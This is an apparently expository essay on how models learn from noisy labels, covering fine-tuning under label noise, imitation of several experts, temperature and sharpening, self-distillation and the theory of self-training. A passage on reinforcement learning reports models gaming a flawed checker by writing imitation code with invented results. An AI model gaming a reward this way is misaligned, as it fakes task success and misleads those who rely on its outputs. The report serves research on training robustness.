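Developers usually fine-tune language models for only a few passes, which works as a kind of early stopping. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tests GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion) on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation. Some of its sentiment results appeared earlier. Most runs made two or three passes over 10,000 or 20,000 examples. To add noise, the researchers flipped sentiment labels, swapped in answers from other questions, and replaced translations with unrelated French sentences. The table gives accuracy for sentiment, F1 for question answering, and BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) for translation, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

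| Task | Model | Correct labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 75.5 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 57.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 85.1 |
| Question answering | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 31.6 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 49.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 73.9 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.4 |

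Noise in the inputs mattered far less than noise in the labels. Typos or grammatical mistakes in up to 40% of the reviews changed sentiment accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The two larger models lost only about 2 points on translation when 40% of the references were wrong. Cancellation would explain this, since unrelated French sentences have little in common and don't push the model in a consistent direction. In sentiment classification, each review has only one possible wrong label, so the errors on similar reviews all push the model in the same direction. GPT-2 lost most of its translation score, but it could hardly translate to begin with, and it was trained for 30 passes over the data.

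Single results at 40% noise are unreliable. When the researchers retrained Llama-2 on sentiment with three other random seeds, which change the starting point and the order of the data, it scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. In question answering, it did worse with 30% of the labels wrong (52.2) than with 40%. The score also depends on which labels are corrupted. GPT-2 scored 75.5%, the figure in the table, when the researchers selected labels by their influence on the model, and 82.3% when they selected the same number at random.

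### Errors that push the same way

Early learning protects a student only if training makes few passes over the data and the errors do not reinforce one another. If a teacher takes every sarcastic review literally, the gradients from the wrong labels all point in the same direction, and no correct labels on similar reviews oppose them. The student may then learn the mistake as early as it learns anything else, so stopping sooner does not help. Making few passes does not guarantee protection either, since Burns and colleagues saw strong students start to overfit a weak teacher's labels within a single pass.

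Errors with some structure don't always do this much harm. Rolnick and colleagues biased the wrong labels on MNIST towards particular digits, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with evenly spread noise until the most common wrong digit was almost as frequent as the right one.

Ghiasvand and colleagues compared evenly spread and concentrated label errors by fine-tuning Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, on multiple-choice questions. Only about 37% of the labels were correct. On OpenBookQA, which has four options, the errors were spread evenly across the wrong options, so the correct option was still the most common label. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 61.4%, against 71.6% with correct labels. On PIQA, which has two options, all the errors fell on the one wrong option and outnumbered the correct labels. The model scored 26.3%,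 against 77.8% with correct labels, so it had largely learned to pick the wrong answer.

Another of their tests shows that a model does not always learn the most common label. They concentrated the OpenBookQA errors on the option listed after the correct one. By their weighting, that option received about 42% of the labels, compared with 37% for the correct option. The model still answered 57.8% of the questions correctly. A likely reason is that "the option after the correct one" is a harder pattern to learn than "the correct one", particularly for a pretrained model that can already answer many of the questions and trains for only 200 steps.

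When a model learns from its own attempts, the most dangerous errors are those that match mistakes the model already makes. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on self-improving vision-language models, argues that further training on such errors reinforces them.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such errors in reinforcement learning. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Base, attempted each of 800 mathematics problems several times and received a reward when its final answer matched the label, so a wrong label could mislead it only if it sometimes produced that wrong answer. They compared wrong labels that the model would almost never produce with wrong labels taken from its own attempts. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests. The model's average before training was 24.8.

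| Share of wrong labels | Answers the model would not produce | The model's own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Training on wrong answers the model would not produce itself mostly wasted training time. When 90% of the labels were wrong, training on its own wrong answers left the model worse than before training. With half the labels wrong, increasing the number of problems from 800 to 4,000 raised the scores to 40.5 and 37.8, so the extra data helped more when the errors were not the model's own.

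Yang and colleagues also found an early-learning phase. They replaced half the labels with the model's own wrong answers. At first, the model's most frequent answer became more likely to be correct, even on mislabelled problems, but progress then stalled at about 60%. They used this phase to repair the labels, replacing a problem's label when one answer had been the most frequent for some time and was becoming more frequent. This raised the average score from 35.5 to 41.9.

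A model can learn to exploit errors even in a single pass over the data. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models by reinforcement learning on decimal arithmetic, with new problems at every step. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors in the checker only delayed this rise. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write imitation code with an invented result, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" was less harmful. Accuracy levelled off below 90%, because that word tended to accompany sound working.

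The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers. Near misses on one side all push the model's estimates in the same direction. Part of the damage is specific to reinforcement learning, where the model can produce more and more of the answers that the checker wrongly accepts. A similar collapse is less likely in fine-tuning on a fixed set of written answers, because the share of bad labels cannot grow during training.

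## Why text generators copy an error rate unless their output is sharpened

A classifier outputs its most likely label. If it gives a photograph a 60% chance of showing a cat and a 40% chance of showing a dog, it outputs "cat" every time. Language models usually *sample* instead, drawing an answer at random according to the probabilities they have learned. A classifier that sampled would output "dog" for 40% of such photographs. The network that learned to read digits from labels that were only 20% correct would be right about 20% of the time if it matched the label probabilities and sampled from them.

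Suppose that for every prompt, 70% of a teacher's revisions are good. Cross-entropy is lowest when the student's probabilities match those in the data, so a perfectly fitted student writes a good answer 70% of the time. If it could always choose the more likely outcome, good or bad, all its answers would be good.

Developers can make a model favour its most likely option by lowering its *temperature*. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two outcomes, a temperature of 0.5 turns a 70% chance into 84%, and 0.25 turns it into 97%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks only the most likely option, which is called *greedy decoding*. Language models apply the temperature separately to each *token* (a word or part of a word), which for long answers can give a different result from applying it to whole answers.

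### Imitating several experts

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) studies when a model trained to imitate several experts can outperform all of them. In this setting, a randomly chosen expert labels each input, and a reward r(x, y) measures how good output y is for input x. The model has unlimited data and can represent any function. It achieves *transcendence* if its average reward on test inputs is higher than the best single expert's.

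Their first proposition rules this out for a model that samples at temperature 1. The model with the lowest cross-entropy is the average of the experts' distributions, so its reward is the average of their rewards:

R(model) = (R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)) / k ≤ R(best expert)

With a single teacher, the student copies the teacher's error rate. Much the same applies to one round of critique and revision in the procedure of Bai and colleagues, which picks one of 16 principles at random, regardless of the prompt. If we treat the model under each principle as a separate teacher, a student that imitates the revisions exactly cannot outperform the model revising under the best principle.

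By the second proposition, sampling outperforms the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always picking the most likely output does. The other two propositions give cases in which this happens.

In the third proposition, a single expert knows the right answer but picks an output at random with probability ρ. With 30 possible outputs and ρ = 0.9, the expert is right only 13% of the time, but each wrong output comes up 3% of the time. The right answer is therefore the most likely output, so a student sampled at low temperature is almost always right.

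The fourth proposition is about experts who complement each other. Suppose there are ten possible outputs and five experts, each of whom is always right on a different fifth of the inputs and guesses at random on the rest. Each expert is right 28% of the time, and so is a student that learns to imitate the whole group and samples its outputs. For any input, the student gives the right output a probability of 28% and each wrong one 8%, so greedy decoding, which picks the most probable output, is always right.

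Both results require errors to be spread over many outputs. When most revisions share a fault, lowering the temperature makes the student repeat it more often. For example, if 60% of the revisions for some kind of prompt share a fault, a student that samples gives a good answer 40% of the time, while one that always chooses the more likely outcome never does.

### Chess players and their blunders

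Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, written out as lists of moves. The training data didn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model trained only on games between players below a certain rating, and the researchers rated the models by having them play the chess program Stockfish.

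The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity, since weaker players' moves varied more in positions that occurred often enough to compare. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, whereas the mistakes of 1500 players are apparently more alike. Network size may also have contributed, since the two successful models stopped at about the same level despite learning from players of different strength.

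The improvement came largely from a small number of positions. Across 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning from a position by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This would be expected if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, each in a different way. Even at the low temperature, where the model almost always plays its most likely move, it chose Stockfish's preferred move only 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at temperature 1.

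### Experts who make different mistakes

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the experts' errors directly. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, gave each simulated expert a mixture of true and false beliefs, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs the experts wrote. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as the experts.

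The number of experts matters because each expert repeats their own false beliefs in every paragraph. With 100 experts, the false answers differ, so the true one stands out. A model that revises all the training data by itself is in some ways like a single expert.

Abreu and colleagues also describe an exception to the rule that exact imitation cannot beat the best expert. The rule assumes that every expert is equally likely to label any input, but people tend to write more about subjects they know. Suppose a lawyer and a chemist are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 30% on the other's, and each writes 90% of the texts on their own subject. Averaged over both subjects, each is right 60% of the time. A student that samples is right 84% of the time, because the expert on each subject wrote most of the texts it learned from.

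For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of improvement requires

E[(r(a) − r(b)) · (g(a) − g(b))] > 0

where r(a) and r(b) are the experts' rewards on an input, and g(a) and g(b) are the chances that each of them wrote about it. In their experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy from experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided that there were enough experts and they kept mostly to what they knew. A single model that revises every prompt gives the student no such benefit.

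The models could also combine two facts when no single expert knew both, though less reliably. On questions that required this, a model with a billion parameters scored 34%, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. The model scored over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step.

### Many good wordings and one bad one

The calculation that turned 70% into 100% had only two options, "good" and "bad". But a language model's options are strings of text, and many different strings can be good answers.

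Suppose that 70% of the revisions for a prompt are good and are spread evenly over 1,000 different wordings. The other 30% are all the same refusal, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Each good wording has a probability of 0.07%, so the refusal is by far the most likely string. A student that samples from this distribution gives a good answer 70% of the time, but it would always refuse if it output only the most likely string. Even fairly mild sharpening, such as squaring each string's probability and rescaling, reduces the share of good answers from 70% to about 0.5%.

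The table compares this case with two others in which 70% of the revisions are good.

| How the bad revisions arise | Sampling | Most likely outcome | Most likely string |
|---|---|---|---|
| By chance on every prompt; one good wording, many bad ones | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| By chance on every prompt; many good wordings, one bad one | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| On every attempt at 30% of the prompts | 70% | 70% | 70% |

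Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, worked out when the most likely string is bad. Let there be n equally likely good texts and m equally likely bad ones, and let ε be the share of the data that is bad. Each bad text has a probability of ε/m and each good one (1−ε)/n, so a bad text is the most likely whenever

ε > m / (m + n)

If a short sentence has 20 acceptable translations and 10 bad ones, with equal probabilities within each group, each bad translation is more likely than any acceptable one when the error rate is above one third. For a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable abstracts and 10 bad ones, an error rate just above 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. Both calculations assume that the student has learned the probabilities perfectly, so neither result comes from a mistake by the student.

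They also searched for real models' most likely responses. For LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model, the most likely response to 70.7% of 1,000 instructions was empty. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA's most likely response contained text were factual questions with a single correct answer, where good responses vary little.

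When the errors are more varied than the good answers, the most likely string is better than a typical sample. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story contains ten mistakes on average, but the most likely story contains none.

Revisions probably contain both kinds of error. Factual slips can take many forms, but refusals and stock warnings tend to repeat the same words. Greedy decoding will not always produce the stock answer, even when it is the most likely complete string, because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose the stock answer is a refusal that begins with "I'm". If half of all answers begin with "To" and lead to good advice, greedy decoding starts with "To" and never reaches the refusal. If the good answers begin in many different ways, it starts with "I'm" and produces the refusal.

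### Sharpening and coverage

Huang and colleagues use *sharpening* for any process that moves a model towards answers with a higher *self-reward*, a score that the model supplies. The score might be the model's verdict when asked to judge an answer, but their theory uses the simplest choice, the log-probability of the whole answer. A model can easily calculate the log-probability of a given answer. Finding the answer with the highest score can be extremely hard, though, because there are so many possible strings.

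Their basic method, mentioned earlier, is to fine-tune a model on the answer it rates highest among N samples. For this to work, the most likely answer must turn up among the samples. They measure how hard that is with a *coverage coefficient*,

C = E[1 / π(y* | x)]

where π(y* | x) is the probability the model gives to its most likely answer y* to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts. If that probability is always 1 in 20, C is 20, and it takes 20 attempts on average to see the answer once.

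Huang and colleagues proved that if N is about (C/ε)·log(1/δ) and there are enough prompts, the fine-tuned model puts at least 1−δ of its probability on the most likely answer for all but a share ε of prompts. The proof assumes that the model being trained can represent the distribution of the selected answers. They also proved that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a total number of samples that grows in proportion to C. C can be very large for long free text, because even the most likely answer may have a tiny probability. They give a weaker version of the result for answers that are nearly the most likely.

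Partial sharpening is enough if it raises the probability of the most likely answer above one half. Greedy decoding is then certain to find that answer, because each of its tokens must have more than half of the probability at its position.

The guarantee concerns only how likely an answer is, so Huang and colleagues tested whether likely answers are also good. They sampled 50 answers to each question, mostly in mathematics, science and logic, and kept the one with the highest log-probability. This beat sampling at temperature 1 for every combination of model and task, and beat greedy decoding for many of them. It did worse than greedy decoding where the model was weak or where the most likely answers were short and skipped the reasoning. Taking a majority vote over the final answers usually worked better than choosing the most likely string, because a vote groups together all the ways of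 reaching the same answer. Voting avoids the problem of many wordings, but it needs a final answer that a program can extract, which advice about mould does not have.

They then fine-tuned two models on the selected answers, using four model-task pairs where selection had already worked well. Sampling from the fine-tuned Phi3.5-Mini beat the original model's greedy accuracy by 19.2% on competition mathematics problems, 12.5% on logic puzzles and 1.8% on school mathematics. Mistral-7B gained 8.9% on the competition problems. These figures come from the best point in each training run, so they somewhat overstate the gains.

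### Training a model on its own sharpened distribution

Instead of keeping only the most likely answer, one can raise the probability of every complete answer to a power α above 1 and rescale. The result is the *power distribution*. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derived exactly when a higher power improves the answers. If R(α) is the average true quality of answers to a prompt, then

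dR/dα = Cov(true quality, log-probability)

where the covariance is taken under the power distribution itself. Sharpening a little further helps if better answers tend to be more probable, and harms if they tend to be less probable. In the example with the stock refusal, the covariance is negative.

Lowering the temperature does not produce the power distribution, because it adjusts each token's probability without considering what is likely to follow. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi et al., 2026) shows this with answers made of two letters. The first letter is "a" with probability 0.6 and "b" with probability 0.4. After "a", the next letter is "a" 90% of the time, and after "b" it is equally likely to be either. The power distribution here squares the probabilities of complete answers, which leaves 21% on those that begin with "b". Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares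 the probabilities at each step instead and leaves 31%. The power distribution gives "b" less weight because no single answer beginning with "b" is very likely.

Sampling from the power distribution takes many attempts per question, so Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues train a student copy of the model to produce similar answers in one attempt. The student writes 16 candidate answers in blocks of 64 tokens. After each block, a frozen copy of the original model scores the candidates, and when the scores become too uneven, the program drops low-scoring candidates and duplicates high-scoring ones. The student then trains on its finished answers without labels for which are correct, giving more weight to answers that are more probable under the frozen copy's power distribution.

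The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that were correct with α = 4. MATH500 contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains school problems.

| Model | Temperature | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 50.3 | 59.3 |
| Trained | 1 | 73.3 | 86.5 |
| Original | 0.25 | 70.1 | 76.1 |
| Trained | 0.25 | 78.5 | 91.1 |

On MATH500, lowering the original model's temperature raised its score by 20 points, almost as much as the 23 points from training, and doing both raised it by 28. In a separate test on 250 problems, the original model scored 66.8% with a single answer and 79.2% when it used 16 candidates per question. The trained model scored 78.4% with a single answer, which is 94% of the gain the original model got from using 16 candidates.

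The benefit varies by model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 0.6 points on MATH500 from a lower temperature and about 3 from training. It did worse without a term in the loss that keeps the student from concentrating on too few answers. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already learned from rewards for correct answers, gained nothing from a lower temperature but 4.4 points from training. Four models trained this way on mathematics alone also improved by 3.5 to 5.3 points at writing short programs.

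We can estimate how far a student has moved towards the power distribution by assuming that training raised all its token probabilities to the same power, then comparing the student before and after training to find that power. For a smaller student learning from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the estimated power was 2.02, well short of the target of 4. Ordinary distillation from the same teacher at low temperature gave 1.14.

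All these tests have answers that a program can check, and competent models tend to assign higher probability to correct answers to such questions than to wrong ones. It is harder to know whether that holds for advice, where the most probable reply may be dull or evasive.

### Fine-tuning on unselected revisions

Fine-tuning on unselected revisions has no sharpening step of its own. Bai and colleagues did not limit training to the revisions the model rated highest, so minimizing cross-entropy fits the student to all of them, including the bad ones.

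Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, examine the extreme case of a model trained on its own unaltered samples. The average update is

Σ p(v) · ∇ log p(v) = ∇ Σ p(v) = ∇ 1 = 0

where p(v) is the probability of token v and ∇ is the gradient. The probabilities always add up to 1, so on average training changes nothing. To get an improvement, one has to change the samples. Zhang, Bai and colleagues sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, altered the temperature and excluded unlikely tokens, and trained on the results without checking whether the programs worked. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming problems. Adjusting the temperature of the original model gave at most 43.5%.

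They suggest that training removes unlikely tokens where only one continuation makes sense, but keeps several options where more than one does. No single temperature can do both. The model still reached 48.1% after training on samples so garbled that about 62% contained no code, so the effect does not seem to depend much on correct labels.

Developers who generate revisions at a low temperature, or who filter them, therefore partly sharpen the output. But this also improves the labels, so the student has to be more accurate to outperform them. The same is true of training on the best of N samples.

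Making few passes over the data may keep a student from memorising bad revisions, but this helps a classifier more than a model that samples its output. In the earlier example of 100 cat photographs, the network settled at a probability of 0.6 for "cat" before it memorised anything, so a model that sampled from that distribution would still be wrong 40% of the time.

Incomplete training can also leave a student worse than its labels. Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on approximate samples from its own power distribution for 500 problems. That sampling method scored 71.4% on MATH500. The student scored 64.3% at temperature 1 and 72.2% at temperature 0.25, so it matched its teacher only at the lower temperature.

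Low-temperature decoding is the most plausible source of sharpening for a student trained on unselected revisions. It can remove errors that appear in a minority of the revisions for a prompt, unless the good answers vary so much that a stock phrase is more probable than any one of them. The teacher can also use a lower temperature, so a fair test has to give both models the same decoding settings. Otherwise the student may appear to outperform its teacher only because their settings differ.

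## Expansion and separation: the assumptions behind self-training

A student that decodes at a low temperature can correct errors that vary from one attempt at a prompt to the next. If the teacher gets an input wrong on every attempt, any correction has to come from other inputs. Theories of *self-training*, in which a model trains on pseudolabels from an earlier version of itself or from a similar model, give conditions under which this happens. The best-known result relies on two assumptions about the inputs. *Expansion* means roughly that the inputs a teacher gets wrong are close to many correctly labelled inputs. *Separation* means that nearby inputs rarely belong to different classes.

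### From Scudder to Noisy Student

Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern. If a teacher tells the machine when the pattern is present, it converges to the best possible detector. Scudder then replaced the teacher with the machine's own output. The machine no longer converges to the best detector, but he calculated that it does almost as well in any practical case.

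Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied the idea to words with two meanings, such as "plant". He began by treating "life" near "plant" as a clue to the living thing and "manufacturing" as a clue to the factory. These clues labelled 188 of 7,538 occurrences. His program then looked for other words that accompanied each meaning, such as "animal" and "equipment", used them to label more occurrences, and repeated the process. It also relied on a word almost always keeping one meaning throughout a document. With initial clues taken from dictionary definitions, the method averaged 96.5% accuracy on 12 words. A similar classifier trained on hand-labelled examples, without the information about documents, averaged 96.1%. An occurrence kept its label only while the program remained confident in it, so later evidence could overturn early mistakes.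 But Yarowsky warned that a strong clue could become entrenched as evidence for the wrong meaning.

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, trained two classifiers on different parts of each input to identify the home pages of university courses. One classifier used the words on a page, and the other used the words in links pointing to it. Both started from the same 12 labelled pages, and in each round each classifier labelled the pages it was most confident about as training data for the other. The combined error fell from 11.1% to 5.0%.

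Blum and Mitchell also proved that co-training works if the two views are independent of each other within each class. The first classifier's mistakes then act as class-conditional noise in the second classifier's training labels, so the results from label-noise theory apply. Real views are rarely independent within each class. In *Co-Training and Expansion* (2004), Balcan, Blum and Yang replaced independence with a much weaker condition, the first version of expansion. It requires that there always be a fair number of inputs on which one classifier is confident and the other is not, so that one can provide labels the other lacks. But their proof assumed that the classifiers are never wrong when confident, so it could not explain how a student corrects a teacher's mistakes.

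Dong-Hyun Lee brought pseudolabels to neural networks in 2013, using the class to which a network assigns the highest probability as the label. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues point out in their survey *Self-Training* (2022) that if a classifier labels all the data and a new classifier learns those labels, the new one will perform exactly like the old one. Many methods therefore keep only the labels the classifier is most confident about.

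In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) made the student's task harder than the teacher's. The teacher labelled clean photographs, while the student had to produce the same labels from distorted copies, with parts of its network switched off at random. The student was also at least as large as the teacher. It trained on the original labelled photographs and 81 million others, selected from a pool of 300 million using a classifier's confidence in its labels. After three rounds, the final student scored 88.4% on ImageNet. The same network scored 85.5% without self-training, and the previous best model, trained on 3.5 billion tagged Instagram photographs, scored 86.4%. Most of the improvement came in the first round, after which the student scored 87.6%.

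### Neighbourhoods, expansion and separation

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) explains why a student that has to label distorted inputs consistently can outperform its teacher. The theory assumes that each input has one true class and that the teacher gives it one label, which may be wrong. It therefore covers the systematic errors that most label-noise models cannot handle.

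They start from a *transformation set* B(x), the inputs that count as small variations of x. It contains everything within a small distance r of x itself or of an allowed alteration of x, such as a shifted or recoloured copy of a photograph. Two inputs are *neighbours* if their transformation sets overlap:

N(x) = { x′ : B(x) and B(x′) have an input in common }

For example, two photographs of dogs are neighbours if a slight change to each could produce the same picture. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set V contains the members of V and all their neighbours.

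Let P_i(V) be the share of class i that lies in V. A class satisfies *(a, c)-expansion* if, for every set V that makes up at most a share a of the class,

P_i(N(V)) ≥ min( c · P_i(V), 1 )

With a = 0.1 and c = 6, any tenth of the class has a neighbourhood that covers at least six tenths of the class, and any hundredth has one that covers at least six hundredths.

We can picture the class as a graph, with a dot for every input and a line between neighbours. Suppose the teacher mislabelled 1,000 of the class's 10,000 dots, and we colour those red and the rest green. With c = 6, any 500 red dots have a neighbourhood of at least 3,000 dots. At most 1,000 of those can be red, so at least 2,000 are green. A large group of red dots must therefore have green neighbours.

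The *consistency loss* R(G) of a classifier G is the share of inputs x for which at least one variation in B(x) gets a different label from x. This measure is strict because one such variation is enough, and later theory replaces it with an average. *Separation* with failure rate μ means that a classifier that assigns every input its true class has a consistency loss of at most μ. If μ is 0.5%, at most one input in 200 has a variation that belongs to another class.

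Older theories of learning from unlabelled data often assume that the inputs of each class form a tight cluster. Under the weaker assumption of expansion, members of a class can be far apart, even farther from one another than from members of other classes, as long as chains of neighbours connect them.

### Why expansion concerns the population

Expansion is an assumption about the *population*, meaning all the inputs that could occur. It almost never holds for a training set, because hardly any two examples in it are close enough to be neighbours.

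Wei and colleagues illustrate this with classes shaped like round clouds (Gaussian distributions) in a space with d dimensions. If d = 10,000 and each cloud has a standard deviation of 0.01 in every direction, two random members of the same class differ only slightly in each direction, but the differences add up to a distance of about 1.41. Inputs here are neighbours if they are within 0.01 of each other, so a training set of any realistic size would contain no neighbours.

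In the population, however, the same clouds expand. If a plane through the centre of a cloud cuts it in half and V is one of the halves, every input within 0.01 of the plane on the other side is a neighbour of V. Since 0.01 is one standard deviation, the neighbourhood covers 84% of the class, which is 1.68 times as much as V. A flat cut gives the smallest neighbourhood of any set this size, and smaller sets grow by a larger factor, so the clouds satisfy (0.5, 1.5)-expansion. Tripling the neighbourhood radius gives (0.16, 6)-expansion.

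Two classes can be well separated even when the centres of their clouds are only a small multiple of 0.03 apart. Members of the same class are much farther apart than the centres, so a method that grouped training examples by distance would fail.

A student is trained on a finite sample of the population, so its consistency on the training examples has to extend to the inputs between them. This can happen in a neural network because the same parameters determine its output on every input. Wei and colleagues proved that if a network can separate the true classes with a large margin, the number of unlabelled examples it needs grows only polynomially with the dimension. Earlier guarantees, for methods that compare each input with nearby examples, required a number that grows exponentially with the dimension.

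They also looked for expansion in realistic images, using the image generator BigGAN so that they could search among all the pictures it could produce instead of a fixed collection. They trained a classifier to sort its pictures into ten broad classes, such as dog, truck and fruit, with 93.74% accuracy. For 20% of a fresh sample, they found a very similar picture that the classifier got wrong, with an average change of 0.024 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Misclassified pictures made up 6.3% of the total, so their neighbourhood was about 3.2 times as large as the set of mistakes. The test covers only the mistakes as a whole, but the theory also needs smaller groups of mistakes to expand.

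When Wei and colleagues used this classifier as the teacher and trained a student to be consistent, accuracy rose to 95.69%. The student correctly classified 67% of the pictures the search had found that the teacher misclassified, and it corrected those closest to the starting picture most often. This fits the idea that correctly labelled neighbours help correct the errors.

### The theorem

The main theorem assumes separation with failure rate μ, and two further conditions:

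- The teacher mislabels less than one third of every class.
- In every class, sets up to the size of the teacher's largest share of mistakes in any class expand by a factor of more than 3.

The constant c in the theorem is the smaller of this expansion factor and 1 divided by the teacher's highest error rate in any class. The cap is needed because a neighbourhood cannot be larger than the whole class, so a set that makes up 20% of the class can grow at most fivefold.

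Let D(G) be the share of inputs on which a student G disagrees with the teacher. Wei and colleagues consider the student that minimises

L(G) = (c+1)/(c−1) · D(G) + 2c/(c−1) · R(G) − (teacher's error)

The last term is the same for every student, so training only has to balance agreement with the teacher against consistency. With c = 6, each percentage point of disagreement adds 1.4 points to the total, and each point of inconsistency adds 2.4.

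Their central lemma is that, under expansion, no student's true error is higher than L(G). This is useful because neither D(G) nor R(G) depends on knowing the correct labels. The theorem follows by working out L for a classifier that is always right. Such a classifier disagrees with the teacher exactly where the teacher is wrong, and its inconsistency is at most μ, so its L is at most

2/(c−1) · (teacher's error) + 2c/(c−1) · μ

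The student that minimises L has an L no higher than this, and its error is at most its L, so its error is below the same limit.

With a teacher error rate of 10%, c = 6 and μ = 0.5%, the first term is 4% and the second is 1.2%, so the student's error is at most 5.2%, about half the teacher's. The table gives the limit for other values, assuming the teacher's error rate is the same in every class.

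| Teacher's error | c | μ | Student's error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0.5% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 4 | 0.5% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 6 | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 6 | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 5 | 0.5% | 11.3% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 0.5% | 27.1% |

At c = 3 the theorem guarantees no improvement, even with perfect separation. It also guarantees none at c = 6 if one input in 40 has a variation in another class. The last three rows use the largest c possible at each error rate. If the teacher is wrong 30% of the time, the guaranteed gain is small however well the classes expand.

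These are worst-case limits, and a student may do much better. In the BigGAN experiment, the best guarantee from a factor of 3.2 would have been an error of at most about 5.7%, and the student's actual error was 4.3%.

### Why keeping a mistake costs more than it saves

The proof is easiest to follow when the student is perfectly consistent and the classes are perfectly separated. In the earlier example, the class has 10,000 inputs, 1,000 of them mislabelled, and c = 6. A student that got every input right would disagree with 1,000 labels. Wei and colleagues ask how many mistakes a student could make while disagreeing with at most 1,000 labels.

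Suppose the student keeps 300 of the teacher's mistakes. Those 300 inputs have a neighbourhood of at least 1,800, of which the teacher mislabelled at most 1,000, so at least 800 are correctly labelled. A consistent student must label neighbours alike, because they share a variation and each must get the same label as that variation. It therefore gets those 800 inputs wrong too. Keeping the 300 mistakes avoids 300 disagreements with the teacher but adds at least 800. The student then disagrees with the teacher on at least 1,500 inputs, compared with 1,000 if it were right about everything.

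More generally, if the student keeps k of m mistakes, it must make at least c·k − m new ones. The new mistakes cannot outnumber the kept ones, or the student would disagree with more than m labels. So

c·k − m ≤ k, which means k ≤ m/(c−1)

With m = 1,000 and c = 6, the student can keep at most 200 mistakes and make at most 200 new ones, for a total of at most 400 errors, or 4%, which matches the first term of the theorem. The kept and new mistakes can each amount to 1/(c−1) of the teacher's error, so their sum is guaranteed to be smaller than the teacher's error only if c exceeds 3.

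This count follows the links in the graph for only one step. A perfectly consistent student would do better than this count implies, because its new mistakes have neighbours of their own, which it would also have to get wrong. The full proof allows for students that are inconsistent on some inputs. An inconsistent input can break the link between a mistake and its correctly labelled neighbour, so L(G) includes a separate penalty for inconsistency.

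The proof works as long as every sizeable part of the teacher's mistakes has more correctly labelled neighbours in its own class than it has members. Other small sets do not have to expand, and how the rest of the class is connected makes no difference.

The lemma also implies that if the inputs expand, an inaccurate teacher cannot be fully consistent. A student that copies its teacher has no disagreement with it, so if c is 6 and the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, the teacher must be inconsistent on at least 8.3% of inputs. Some inputs it labels wrongly must border inputs it labels correctly, and training for consistency removes mistakes by penalizing those borders.

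### What happens when an assumption fails

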